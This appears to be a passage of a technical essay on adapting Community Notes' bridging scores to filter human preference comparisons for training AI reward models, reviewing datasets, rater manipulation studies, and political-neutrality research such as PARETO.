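A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear publicly. The note in the first row falls just short with unequal penalties, but would pass easily on one side's votes if the penalties were equal. Wojcik and colleagues made them unequal because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. Notes at −0.08 or below are classed as "not helpful", and those in between need more ratings. In data up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues found that 7.9% of 1.85 million notes were classed as helpful and 88.1% needed more ratings.

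The last row shows that the intercept behaves more like an average across the axis than a lowest-share score. Three of the five raters on one side reject the note, yet its intercept is 0.49, because enthusiasm at one end can outweigh mild opposition at the other. X has other checks that catch such cases. Andreou and Sirivianos list a rule that the note factor must be between -0.5 and 0.5, which this note would fail. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the axis.

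Having few ratings per rater causes a different problem. Such raters stay near zero on the viewpoint axis, and Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model treats them as neutral. In a preference dataset with a handful of judgments per rater, almost everyone would be near zero. The viewpoint term would then explain almost nothing, and the note intercept would be little more than an average of the votes. A developer could believe the filter was selecting agreement across a divide when it was selecting large majorities.

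Community Notes has some protection against this. The original version left out raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, X also adds extreme ratings from invented raters and refits the model. It apparently then judges a note by the lower end of the resulting intercepts, which works like the confidence bound described above.

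The original version also fitted the model twice. After the first fit, it removed raters who matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with contributors who had written too many poor notes. Together these filters removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. Instead of removing raters, Goyal and colleagues propose giving each one a continuous weight based on how well their ratings track note quality after the model accounts for viewpoint. On heavily rated notes, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, measured as agreement with the estimates from the full set of ratings because nobody knows a note's true quality. When people rate AI answers, a rater might get a low weight only because their taste is unusual.

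### From rating notes to choosing between answers

Community Notes raters judge one note at a time, while raters of AI answers choose between two. The following adaptation is an illustration, not a published method.

1. **Record choices instead of ratings.** For each comparison *c*, the developer calls one answer A and the other B. A rater's choice counts as 1 for A and 0 for B.
2. **Remove leniency.** A generous rater who likes both answers still has to pick one, so the rater intercept no longer has a job. The developer shows the answers in random order, so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't systematically help A. With the labels A and B also assigned at random, the global mean can go too.
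3. **Predict a probability.** The same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model turns the remaining terms into the chance that rater *u* picks A:

$$P(u \text{ picks } A) = \sigma(q_c + f_u g_c)$$

4. **Penalize the intercept more than the factors.** Here *q* takes the place of the note intercept, and *g* that of the note factor. The developer would have to choose new penalties by testing predictions on held-out choices, since 0.15 and 0.03 suited a different kind of data.
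5. **Score and label the comparison.** The sign of *q* shows which answer a neutral rater would prefer, and its size gives the bridging score. A threshold of 60% for the neutral rater corresponds to a *q* of 0.41. The closeness to the 0.40 used by Community Notes is a coincidence.

Swapping the two labels reverses the signs of *q* and *g* but changes nothing else, so the score doesn't depend on which answer the developer calls A.

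In the worked example, this simple version wrongly passes a comparison that the two groups disagree on. Group 1 is at +1 on the axis and group 2 is at −1, and the first calculation leaves out the penalties. In comparison 2, both groups favour A by three to one, so *q* is 1.10, *g* is zero, and the neutral rater has a 75% chance of picking A. In comparison 1, group 1 favours A by eleven to one and group 2 favours B by three to one. The model puts the neutral rater halfway between them on the log-odds scale, which gives a *q* of 0.65 and a 66% chance of picking A, so the comparison passes. It would still pass with the Community Notes penalties, which would lower *q* only to about 0.57.

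The developer can fix this by scoring both ends of the axis as well as the middle. To do so, the developer calculates the predicted support for A at −1 and at +1 and uses the lower figure, which is 25% for comparison 1 and 75% for comparison 2. This is the lowest-share score again, but it uses positions inferred by the model instead of declared groups.

Several published methods contain parts of this model. *LoRe* (2025) learns from pairwise choices and describes each rater's reward as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses LoRe to build reward models for potential members of a jury. These mixtures describe how raters differ, but they have no separate term for what raters agree on after accounting for those differences.

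*Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) comes closer. It combines a common ranking with each annotator's personal deviations and any bias towards one position on the screen. But it assumes that most people share a preference and that deviations are rare, so it starts from the common ranking and adds personal differences later. Bridging needs to account for personal differences first, because if 60% of raters belong to one camp, a method that starts from the common ranking could easily mistake that camp's taste for a consensus.

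*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes CrowdBT as an extension of Bradley-Terry that also estimates how often each rater agrees with the "true" preference. When groups of raters disagree on a comparison, such a model could wrongly score members of the smaller group as unreliable.

A developer could also avoid the adaptation by asking for ratings of single answers. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) asked participants how far they agreed with candidate statements, then turned those ratings into pairwise preferences to train a reward model. With such ratings, the original Community Notes formula could score each answer, and the developer would keep pairs in which one answer's intercept was clearly higher than the other's. However, the ratings would again reflect each rater's leniency, which the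 scoring model would have to estimate.

### Coordinated manipulation

One-sided support barely raises a bridging score, so fake votes are less effective against it than against a vote count. But Selvam and colleagues study an attack in which coordinated accounts first build rating histories that make them appear to hold different viewpoints. The accounts then all support the same note, and the model scores their votes as agreement across viewpoints.

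In a simulation on public Community Notes data, 100 such accounts each rated 100 notes and ended up spread across most of the axis. Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to lift recent notes over the 0.40 threshold. Among notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten ratings were enough for 7.0% if the accounts kept to the positions reached in the simulation, and for 10.7% if they could use the full range of real raters' positions. The attack could not lift any note with an intercept below −0.05, so it can promote mediocre notes but not ones that raters have clearly rejected. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone-verified accounts.

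These figures are for the core model without X's other defences, such as detecting accounts that often rate together. They also exclude the extra ratings that a newly visible note attracts. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes.

The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. For example, if a note's supporters all sit at −0.5 on the axis and a rater at −1 rejects it, the new point pulls down the far left of the line, which makes the line steeper and raises its height at the centre. A lowest-share score with fixed groups doesn't have this flaw, because a vote against an answer can never raise its share.

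Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one. The Tow Center, writing in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost it after about a day. The center found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another. These appeals show that people try to block notes this way, though the timing doesn't prove that this one caused the change.

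To make the attack harder, X now recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the overall score. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of raters for each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. Goyal and colleagues' quality weights reduced the damage in their own simulated attacks. The weights might help less against this attack, because the attackers' rating histories imitate those of raters who respond to quality as well as viewpoint, so their accounts would probably earn good weights.

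Recruited raters have fewer opportunities for this attack. They usually judge the comparisons a developer assigns to them, and they can't download everyone else's votes to work out where they stand on the axis. An attacker also gains much less from a single comparison than from a public note, since a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. To influence the model, an attacker would need to shift many comparisons on the same subject. Feedback from chatbot users is more exposed if users can choose which answers to rate and open several accounts.

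But with so few raters per comparison, each dishonest vote has more influence. If one rater in group 2 switched from B to A in comparison 3, A's share of that group would rise from 4 of 8 to 5 of 8, and the filter would keep the comparison. Pooled support would rise only from 80% to 85%. If two raters in group 2 switched from A to B in comparison 2, the filter would remove it. Anyone trying to influence the filter would gain the most by recruiting raters from the smaller group.

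Honest raters may also change their behaviour if they know how the developer judges them. Bertani and colleagues compared Community Notes before and after it adopted bridging in 2022. Contributors became less neatly divided into two camps, but the share of negative relationships between them rose from 32% to 39%. One explanation they offer is that new contributors must match the eventual verdicts before they can write notes, and that "not helpful" is the easier verdict to justify. Other changes on the platform could also have caused the rise. Still, dismissing raters for disagreeing with the bridging score would give them a reason to guess what others will choose instead of reporting their own preference. The developer could avoid creating that incentive by checking attention with a few comparisons that have an obvious right answer.

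## How much data would be lost, and which comparisons

A developer who adopts a bridging filter loses data in three ways. Asking 20 people to judge every comparison makes the bridging score more reliable, but it quickly uses up money that could have gone towards new comparisons. Most existing datasets have too little overlap between labellers to score. Some of the comparisons the developer can score will fail the filter.

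### What 100,000 judgments buy

Suppose a developer can pay for 100,000 judgments. With one rater per comparison, those judgments cover 100,000 comparisons, and pooled training uses all of them. With 20 raters per comparison, they cover 5,000, and if 40% of those pass the filter, 2,000 remain. Of the 98,000 missing comparisons, the filter rejected only 3,000, and the developer never collected the other 95,000.

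The 40% is an assumption, but it is close to the 36% of comparisons that pass the 0.6 threshold in the earlier example when 12 raters come from one group and 8 from the other. In that example, both groups split evenly on half of the comparisons, and 70% of each group agrees on the other half. The table shows what the same 100,000 judgments would yield at other levels of overlap.

| Raters per comparison | Comparisons collected | Real agreements kept | Kept only by chance |
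|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 3,840 | 2,700 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 1,460 | 350 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 870 | 90 |
| 80 | 1,250 | 510 | 13 |

Filtering with five raters per comparison keeps the most data, but about 40% of that data passes the filter by chance. Going from 20 raters to 80 removes nearly all of the chance agreements and about two thirds of the real ones.

A developer can save some money by collecting judgments in stages. For example, a developer who plans to ask ten raters from each group could start with three from each, and drop the comparison without asking the rest if all three in one group prefer A and all three in the other prefer B. When 90% of one group prefers A and 90% of the other prefers B, this happens 53% of the time, which reduces the average number of judgments from 20 to about 13. The rule wrongly drops only about 2% of comparisons where 70% of each group prefers the same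 answer.

Two thousand comparisons may still be enough to train a usable reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 6,766 comparisons. It scored 91.5% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. But RewardBench mostly tests general chat quality, safety refusals, maths and code. A small dataset can cover those well and still contain almost nothing about the subjects that divide people, so the developer also needs to know which comparisons are missing.

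### Which public datasets a developer could score

Computing a bridging score from existing data requires several raters on each comparison and some way to group them. If the goal is to reduce polarization, the data should also include political subjects. None of the main public datasets clearly offers all three.

| Dataset | Size | Raters | Raters per comparison | Information about raters | Political content |
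|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | 1 | None | Not a focus |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | 1 | Demographics | Yes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Nvidia) | 7,118 comparisons after filtering | Not stated | Usually 3–5 | None described | Not a focus |
| Community Alignment (Meta) | 233,319 choices | 3,603 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Demographics and politics | In prompts that raters wrote |

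The figures for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), which introduced Community Alignment. The paper also reports that 28 of the 115 HH-RLHF raters supplied most of that dataset's judgments. Even if Anthropic released each rater's politics, researchers could learn little from a group of that size about how the public divides.

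PRISM has the right subject matter, because it asked people to talk to chatbots about values and controversial topics. But each person wrote their own prompts and was the only one to judge the answers. A developer could train a separate reward model on each group's choices and compare the models' scores, but those scores would be predictions of what each group prefers and would include the models' errors.

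In HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, raters overlap on some comparisons, but the data doesn't include party or any other division by which to group the raters. Even with that information, five raters would be too few, because panels that small often agree by chance.

Other large datasets are less suited to this filter. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, so there are no human groups to compare. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by treating the reply with more net votes as the better one. Many people may have voted on each reply, but the net total doesn't show how each person voted. DICES, a safety dataset, has several raters per conversation, but they rate its safety instead of choosing between answers. PARETO, which sorts people into sides issue by issue, has about 19 readers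 per answer.

### The design of Community Alignment

Community Alignment is the general preference dataset that comes closest to what a bridging filter needs. Zhang and colleagues collected it in April–May and September–October 2025. The 3,603 raters came from India (1,192), Brazil (703), the US (672), Italy (531) and France (505), and two thirds of the data is not in English. A labelling company recruited the raters at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

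Each rater held conversations of two to four turns and picked the best of four answers at each turn. The median rater completed 26 conversations and made 67 choices. In some conversations, the researchers supplied the first prompt so that many people would judge the same answers. Raters wrote all the other prompts themselves, so their judgments overlap only on answers to the supplied prompts.

Those prompts began as 1,146 English requests, which professional translators put into the other languages. They cover writing, general knowledge, recommendations, life advice, planning and curiosity about AI. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote both the requests and the answers. For each opening prompt, it produced three answers at once when instructed to represent "diverse values", and a fourth when instructed only to be short and complete.

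Zhang and colleagues told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. Each rater first completed ten training tasks, including some with only one relevant answer to catch people who weren't reading. The researchers removed more than 350 raters for poor work. They asked for written reasons, which accompany 44% of the choices.

Whether the dataset contains political prompts depends on which part of it a developer uses. The researchers told the model that generated the shared prompts to avoid politics, misinformation, and human and civil rights. When raters wrote their own prompts, the researchers invited them to discuss something that mattered to them and gave politics and religion as examples. The political conversations therefore have no planned overlap between raters. Raters can still disagree on shared prompts about religion, family or independence, but a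 developer can't use those prompts to measure how often Democrats and Republicans agree about an answer on gun control.

The overlap is also smaller than it appears. Zhang and colleagues recorded raters' political orientation but didn't balance the sample on it. Among the American raters, 33% call themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning, and the rest are centrists or don't place themselves on either side. A random panel of ten of these Americans would include 1.7 right-leaning raters on average. About 16% of such panels would have none, and only 23% would have three or more. A developer would need panels of about 48 people to get an average of eight right-leaning raters, the size of the smaller group in the earlier examples.

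Having raters choose among four answers further reduces the data for each pair. A rater who picks A prefers it to B, C and D, but hasn't compared B with C. If ten raters spread their choices evenly across the four answers, only five provide information about any given pair.

Community Alignment could still save a developer some of the cost of a new dataset. Collecting ten more choices on each of its 2,582 shared prompts, about 26,000 judgments in all, would give each prompt at least 20 raters. The developer could recruit the new raters from groups that have too few. The developer would also have to collect data on political prompts separately, perhaps starting with prompts that Community Alignment's raters wrote themselves.

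### How often raters disagree

Published disagreement rates can't directly replace the assumed 40% pass rate, because they reflect carelessness, hard questions and individual taste as well as differences between groups.

HelpSteer2-Preference gives an upper estimate of the loss. Its raters scored each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues took the three most similar scores and discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. This removed 10% of the data. They then averaged the three scores and removed another 22% of comparisons because the average rounded to zero, leaving about 70% of the data.

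Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.49 in the raw scores to 0.88 after both steps. Much of that rise is automatic, because dropping the most unusual scores leaves ones that agree more. A comparison can pass even when a large minority strongly objects. If five raters give scores of 2, 2, 3, −3 and −3, the three most similar are 2, 2 and 3, so the comparison stays in the data as a clear preference for the second answer. A bridging filter would reject it if the two objectors were the only Republicans.

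A bridging filter on political prompts would therefore probably keep less than 70%. HelpSteer2-Preference also gave its raters detailed rules for what makes an answer better, such as correctness and following instructions, and told them to prefer the shorter answer when all else was equal. Raters who follow shared rules should agree more often than raters who give their own opinions, as those in Community Alignment did.

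*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of PRISM raters, grouped by country, with the scores of a reward model trained on broad preference data. Across seven countries, including Chile and New Zealand, the model matched the raters' choices 59% of the time on average, ranging from 52% in Mexico to 64% in South Africa. Some of the 41% disagreement, and plausibly most of it, is noise rather than cultural difference, since people in the small repeat test described earlier contradicted their own previous choice 32% of the time. The two studies used different prompts and raters, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the size of the cultural difference.

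The pass rate also depends on how different the two answers are. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the same five countries everyday prompts with answers written to express opposing values, either religious and traditional versus secular, or security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers almost always leaned towards the secular and self-expressive side.

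When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked for four diverse answers together, this rose to 60%. Religious and secular raters may therefore often agree in an ordinary dataset because both answers are secular. A developer who sees a high pass rate should check whether the answers differed on values that divide the groups.

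In the same survey, respondents within each country differed widely along these two value dimensions, but the dimensions explained little of the variation between countries. A filter that groups raters by country could therefore miss a religious division, as in the earlier example with party, and pass more comparisons than one that groups them by religion.

### The selection effect

A filter that removes contested comparisons changes the subject matter of the training data as well as its size. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 comparisons concern values. If 20% of those and 45% of the other 4,000 pass the filter, 2,000 survive, the same number as before. But only 200 of the survivors concern values, so the share that do falls from 20% to 10%.

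The filter can remove comparisons even when the prompt doesn't look political. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer offers comfort through the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time. If religious raters prefer the first and secular raters the second, the filter discards the comparison. The training loss then has no term for that pair, so the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers depends on the language model the developer started from and on the remaining comparisons.

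An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests what happens when the candidate answers don't differ in values. They took PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge always label the more traditional answer as better. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the labeled answers, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. When the answers were independent samples from one model, the trained model gave a more traditional answer than the original model in 49% of comparisons, about the 50% expected if training had no effect. The figure was 56% with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and 81% with answers that the researchers generated to be diverse.

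The labels followed the same rule each time, so the difference came from how much the answers differed. The trained model mostly kept its original habits, which already leaned one way, so deleting contested comparisons is unlikely to produce neutrality by itself. However, a bridging filter would remove value differences in a different way, and a reward model might extrapolate differently from a model that writes answers.

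Selection can also make the remaining reward gaps too large, partly because of chance in which raters are sampled. If 70% of both groups prefer answer A, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model should produce a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. But with 12 raters in one group and 8 in the other, the comparison passes only when enough of the sampled raters favour A. Among the samples that pass, average support for A is 76%, which implies a gap of 1.16. A developer could correct this by using half the raters to decide whether a comparison passes and training on the other half's choices, though each half would be a smaller sample.

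A larger distortion arises when the model applies what it learned from agreed comparisons to contested ones. Suppose two groups of equal size judge 100 comparisons between a cautious answer and a bold one. In 40 of them, 80% of each group prefers the cautious answer. In the other 60, on subjects such as gun ownership, 80% of group 1 prefers the cautious answer and 80% of group 2 prefers the bold one.

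| Training data | Support for the cautious answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 comparisons | 62% | 0.49 |
| The 40 that pass the filter | 80% | 1.39 |
| The 60 that fail, taken alone | 50% | 0 |

A reward model that distinguishes answers only by whether they are cautious would learn a gap of 1.39 from the filtered data and apply it to gun ownership, where the population is evenly split. Pooled training would also get the gun questions wrong, but by less. A model that took the topic into account could in principle score answers to the gun questions differently, but the filter has removed the examples it would need to learn this. Majority labels would widen the gap further, as they do in pooled training.

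The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the language model's original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of the cautious answer over the bold one by

$$e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$$

When β is 1, a gap of 0.49 multiplies the odds by 1.6, and a gap of 1.39 multiplies them by 4. So the filtered reward model would push a chatbot much harder towards caution on guns, even though its training data included no comparisons about them.

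One possible remedy is to keep contested comparisons and train the model to give both answers equal rewards. The loss for such a comparison would be the average of the usual losses for preferring A and for preferring B, which is lowest when the two rewards are equal. This uses judgments the developer has already paid for. However, it would no longer be a filter, and it assumes that equal rewards are right whenever groups disagree, which is doubtful if one answer contains a factual error.

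### Experiments on filtering by agreement

Developers already filter preference data by agreement, but mostly to remove mistakes. Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of comparisons with the widest spread of scores. When they put those comparisons back, the reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used all the raters' scores, instead of the three most similar, it fell to 92.3.

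Restoring the 10% lowered the score by 2.1 points on reasoning, which consists of maths and coding problems, and by 1.5 points on difficult chat questions. It barely changed the score in the benchmark's other two categories, safety and ordinary chat. This pattern suggests that many of the disputed comparisons had a right answer that some raters missed. The effect is small, though. Removing just 42 training prompts that resembled benchmark prompts moved the score by 0.4, and the researchers picked their best checkpoints using RewardBench itself.

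Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, keeping 26 million of the 40 million comparisons they gathered from public sources. In the large automated stage, they kept a comparison if their current reward model favoured the answer the dataset marked as better. If it didn't, language models made the final decision, guided by similar examples that people had checked. They also accepted comparisons whose labels agreed with the judgments of both a reward model trained only on human-checked data and either the language models or the current reward model.

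In a test on an early version with 16 million comparisons, Liu and colleagues found that adding filtered comparisons improved on their starting model, while adding 12 million unfiltered ones didn't. Reversing the labels of the rejected comparisons and putting them back improved it further. In the final 8-billion-parameter models, adding reversed comparisons raised the average across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

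That is good evidence that many of the rejected labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards, but it is no evidence that filtering helps when groups have different values. If religious and secular raters disagree about a comparison, reversing the label only replaces one side's preference with the other's. Benchmarks that mark one answer as correct would give higher scores for agreeing with whichever side their creators chose.

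Liu and colleagues also found that how carefully people check the data matters more than whether they check it at all. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their curation raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had guidelines and could use search engines and AI assistants, the score reached 74.2. For a comparison that turns on a fact, a developer may do better to pay one person to look it up than to ask 20 people for a quick opinion. Having several people rate the same comparison is more valuable when the disagreement is about what people want.

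Filtering with a reward model assumes that the model rejects the right labels. *WorldPM* casts doubt on this for matters of taste. As Wang, Lin and colleagues trained on more StackExchange data, their models got better at spotting flawed answers, and the largest ones also improved on questions with definite answers, but the models didn't improve at predicting subjective preferences. The researchers suggest that this is because people want different things, such as short answers or detailed ones. Once they adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model scored higher than the medium-sized one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help, and they don't settle on a reason.

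The training records in *WorldPM* also show how such a filter could remove a minority preference. Early in training, the model correctly predicted 82% of comparisons in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. A developer who used that early model as a filter would have discarded 18% of the comparisons favoring longer answers and 43% of those favoring shorter ones. The model learned to predict the preference for shorter answers only because those comparisons stayed in the data. *WorldPM* didn't run this filter, and length is not a political division, but a filter could also remove other preferences that are less common in the training data.

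Of these researchers, only Oh and colleagues filter with group differences in mind, and they do the reverse of bridging. For each of the seven countries, they discard the comparisons on which the broad reward model already agrees with local raters, and train on the half or third that remain. They reason that the remaining comparisons show what is distinctive about the country. The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries for one of their reward models. The final column covers only the test comparisons that reflect country-specific preferences.

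| Training data | All test comparisons | Country-specific comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only those the broad model gets wrong | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| The same, with less weight on the strongest disagreements (tuned) | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on disagreements made the model worse than a coin toss overall, presumably because it learned to reverse preferences that the country shares with everyone else. Giving less weight to the strongest disagreements fixed this and did slightly better than training on all the comparisons, while reducing the number used by somewhere from less than half to about two thirds. But it also lost nearly all of the gain on country-specific preferences.

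A bridging filter makes the opposite cut, so the likely risk is that the model learns shared preferences well but has little basis for predicting distinctive ones. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants one chatbot for everyone that doesn't take a group's side. But Oh and colleagues can't fully separate cultural differences from rating errors, because a comparison that the broad model gets wrong may reflect a local value or a careless click. Having several raters from each country judge the same comparisons would help, but PRISM has only one rater per comparison.

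## What kinds of answer the surviving comparisons favour

A reward model can learn about abortion or gun control from bridging-filtered data only if people on opposite sides sometimes like the same answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Their dataset, PARETO, records how 7,434 people in the US rated 1,600 AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Opposing sides often approved of the same answer, but it is hard to turn that approval into comparisons that pass a filter.

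### How PARETO worked

The researchers chose issues that depend on values, such as abortion, the death penalty and a carbon tax. For each issue, they sorted participants by their answer to a survey question that captures the main disagreement, instead of by party. The ten prompts for each issue came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral questions to strongly charged ones on either side. They included questions about why affirmative action isn't racist and why any worker wouldn't want to join a union.

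Every prompt had eight answers. Five were the default replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote two more, one arguing for each side, then condensed those two into a balanced answer of at most 150 words. The balanced answer had a neutral opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a neutral closing.

Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it on statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the five-point scale to a score from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". Because a single answer had only about 19 readers, the main results are averages for each type of answer over an issue's ten prompts. This gives about 93 readers per side if the sides are equal in size.

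### Maximum equal approval

The study's standard of neutrality comes from Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He proposed that an AI system asked about a controversial topic should by default give the answer with *maximum equal approval*, the highest level of approval that all sides can reach together.

Finding it takes two steps. The first removes every answer that some other answer beats, either by pleasing both sides more or by pleasing one side more and the other just as much. The answers left form the Pareto frontier, written P below. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores:

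$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The first step matters because without it, an answer that both sides rate at 0.2 would beat one rated 0.70 and 0.68, since its ratings are equal. With only eight answers to choose from, none may have exactly equal ratings, so the choice could depend on how the developer measures the gap. In practice it made little difference. The researchers also tried the ratio of the two scores and the lower of the two (the lowest-share rule applied to ratings), and the balanced answer won on 60% of issues under all three rules.

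### What both sides approved of

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but scored lower on abortion and healthcare. The table gives averages over the 20 issues.

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it is on the frontier | Issues where it has maximum equal approval |
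|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |

These scores are moderate. An average of 0.60 is less than halfway from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", and it does not mean that 60% of people approved. Still, people with opposite views rated the balanced answer close to "agree", which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find common ground in preference data.

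Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more on average, though on some issues, including school vouchers, most of them pleased conservatives more. Grok's default was nearly even, but it was on the frontier for only one issue because both sides usually liked some other answer better. All the models, and especially their defaults, scored lower on charged prompts than on neutral ones.

Approval of balanced answers was on average less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the reader's own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who object to seeing the other side's case at all, since the balanced answers always gave both sides equal space.

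The loss was only 2% or less on average when the statement was "This AI response is fair". This question is closer to Stray's original proposal, which was to ask people whether an answer fairly included their view among others, not whether it was the answer they wanted. A developer who asks raters which answer is *better* may therefore find much less agreement than one who asks which is *fairer*.

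### Sides that change with the issue

The researchers tested whether one liberal-conservative division could have replaced the 20 separate ones. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's answers vary most, to participants' positions. The first direction matched the liberal-conservative axis, but the second captured almost as much variation, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to the second.

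Each participant had stated a position on only four issues, so most of the table behind this analysis was empty, and the exact directions should be read with some caution. A simpler count supports the same conclusion, since most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. Party would still be informative, because participants who took the liberal side on one issue were more likely to take it on another.

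### Why shared approval may not produce shared preferences

A comparison passes a bridging filter when both groups prefer the same answer, so the losing answer can't be on the Pareto frontier. If both answers are on the frontier, the comparison is either contested, because the groups prefer different answers, or tied. In PARETO, the balanced answer and the answer arguing the conservative side were each on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues, so both were on it for at least 14.

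The averages in the table give a rough idea of what a filter would keep. Eight types of answer make 28 possible pairs. If each side preferred the answer with the higher average, only five pairs would pass:

- Balanced over Grok's default
- Claude's default over Gemini's
- Claude's default over Grok's
- Gemini's default over Grok's
- GPT's default over Llama's

Another 20 pairs would be contested, and in the other three, one side gives both answers the same score to two decimal places. Individual issues would give different results, but on these averages no pair with a one-sided answer passes the filter. The reward model's training data would include no comparison in which the balanced answer beats an argument for one side, even though the balanced answer most often has maximum equal approval.

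So the comparisons that pass the filter can train a reward model to prefer answers on the frontier to answers below it, but they don't determine which answer on the frontier it prefers. That preference depends on how the model extrapolates from those comparisons.

Which answers the surviving comparisons favour also depends on which candidates the developer generates. If every comparison on gun control pairs an argument for stricter laws with an argument against them, none will pass, however many raters judge them. A pair of balanced answers, one clear and one muddled, could easily pass, but it would teach the model to write clearly without teaching it to prefer balance to advocacy. To teach that preference, the developer needs pairs that set a balanced answer against one that both sides like less, such as an evasive reply.

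Ordinary sampling is unlikely to supply the right candidates, because a model's independent answers seldom differ much in values. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably help. Asking for diverse answers does help, but those answers alone would mostly give a bridging filter more contested comparisons. PARETO's method looks more useful. It writes each side's case and then combines them, which also produces a candidate that both sides might accept.

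A developer could instead apply the lowest-share rule to each answer's ratings and label the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The balanced answer averages 0.67 on this measure, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for the one-sided answers, so the reward model would learn to prefer balance. But conservatives on average preferred the conservative argument to the balanced answer, so this label would contradict their preference. This may be a good way to settle a disagreement, but it keeps comparisons that a filter for agreement would remove.

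### Turning ratings into comparisons

Nobody in PARETO read two answers on the same issue, so the pairs above rest on two assumptions. One is that most members of a side prefer the answer with the higher average rating from that side. Suppose everyone on one side would give answer A a score of 0.5, while 60% of them would give answer B 0.75 and the rest would give it 0. B's average would be 0.45, lower than A's, but 60% of the side would choose B.

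The other assumption is that people choose the answer they would rate higher. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and direct choices for 500 pairs of answers, and the two gave different results for 58% of the pairs. That figure overstates how often preferences reversed, because a tie in one format and a preference in the other counted as a difference. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a weak model by current standards, and the inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality. People often disagreed even when using the same format, and a fourth person's direct choice matched the majority of the first three only 62.7% of the time, with half credit if just one side called it a tie.

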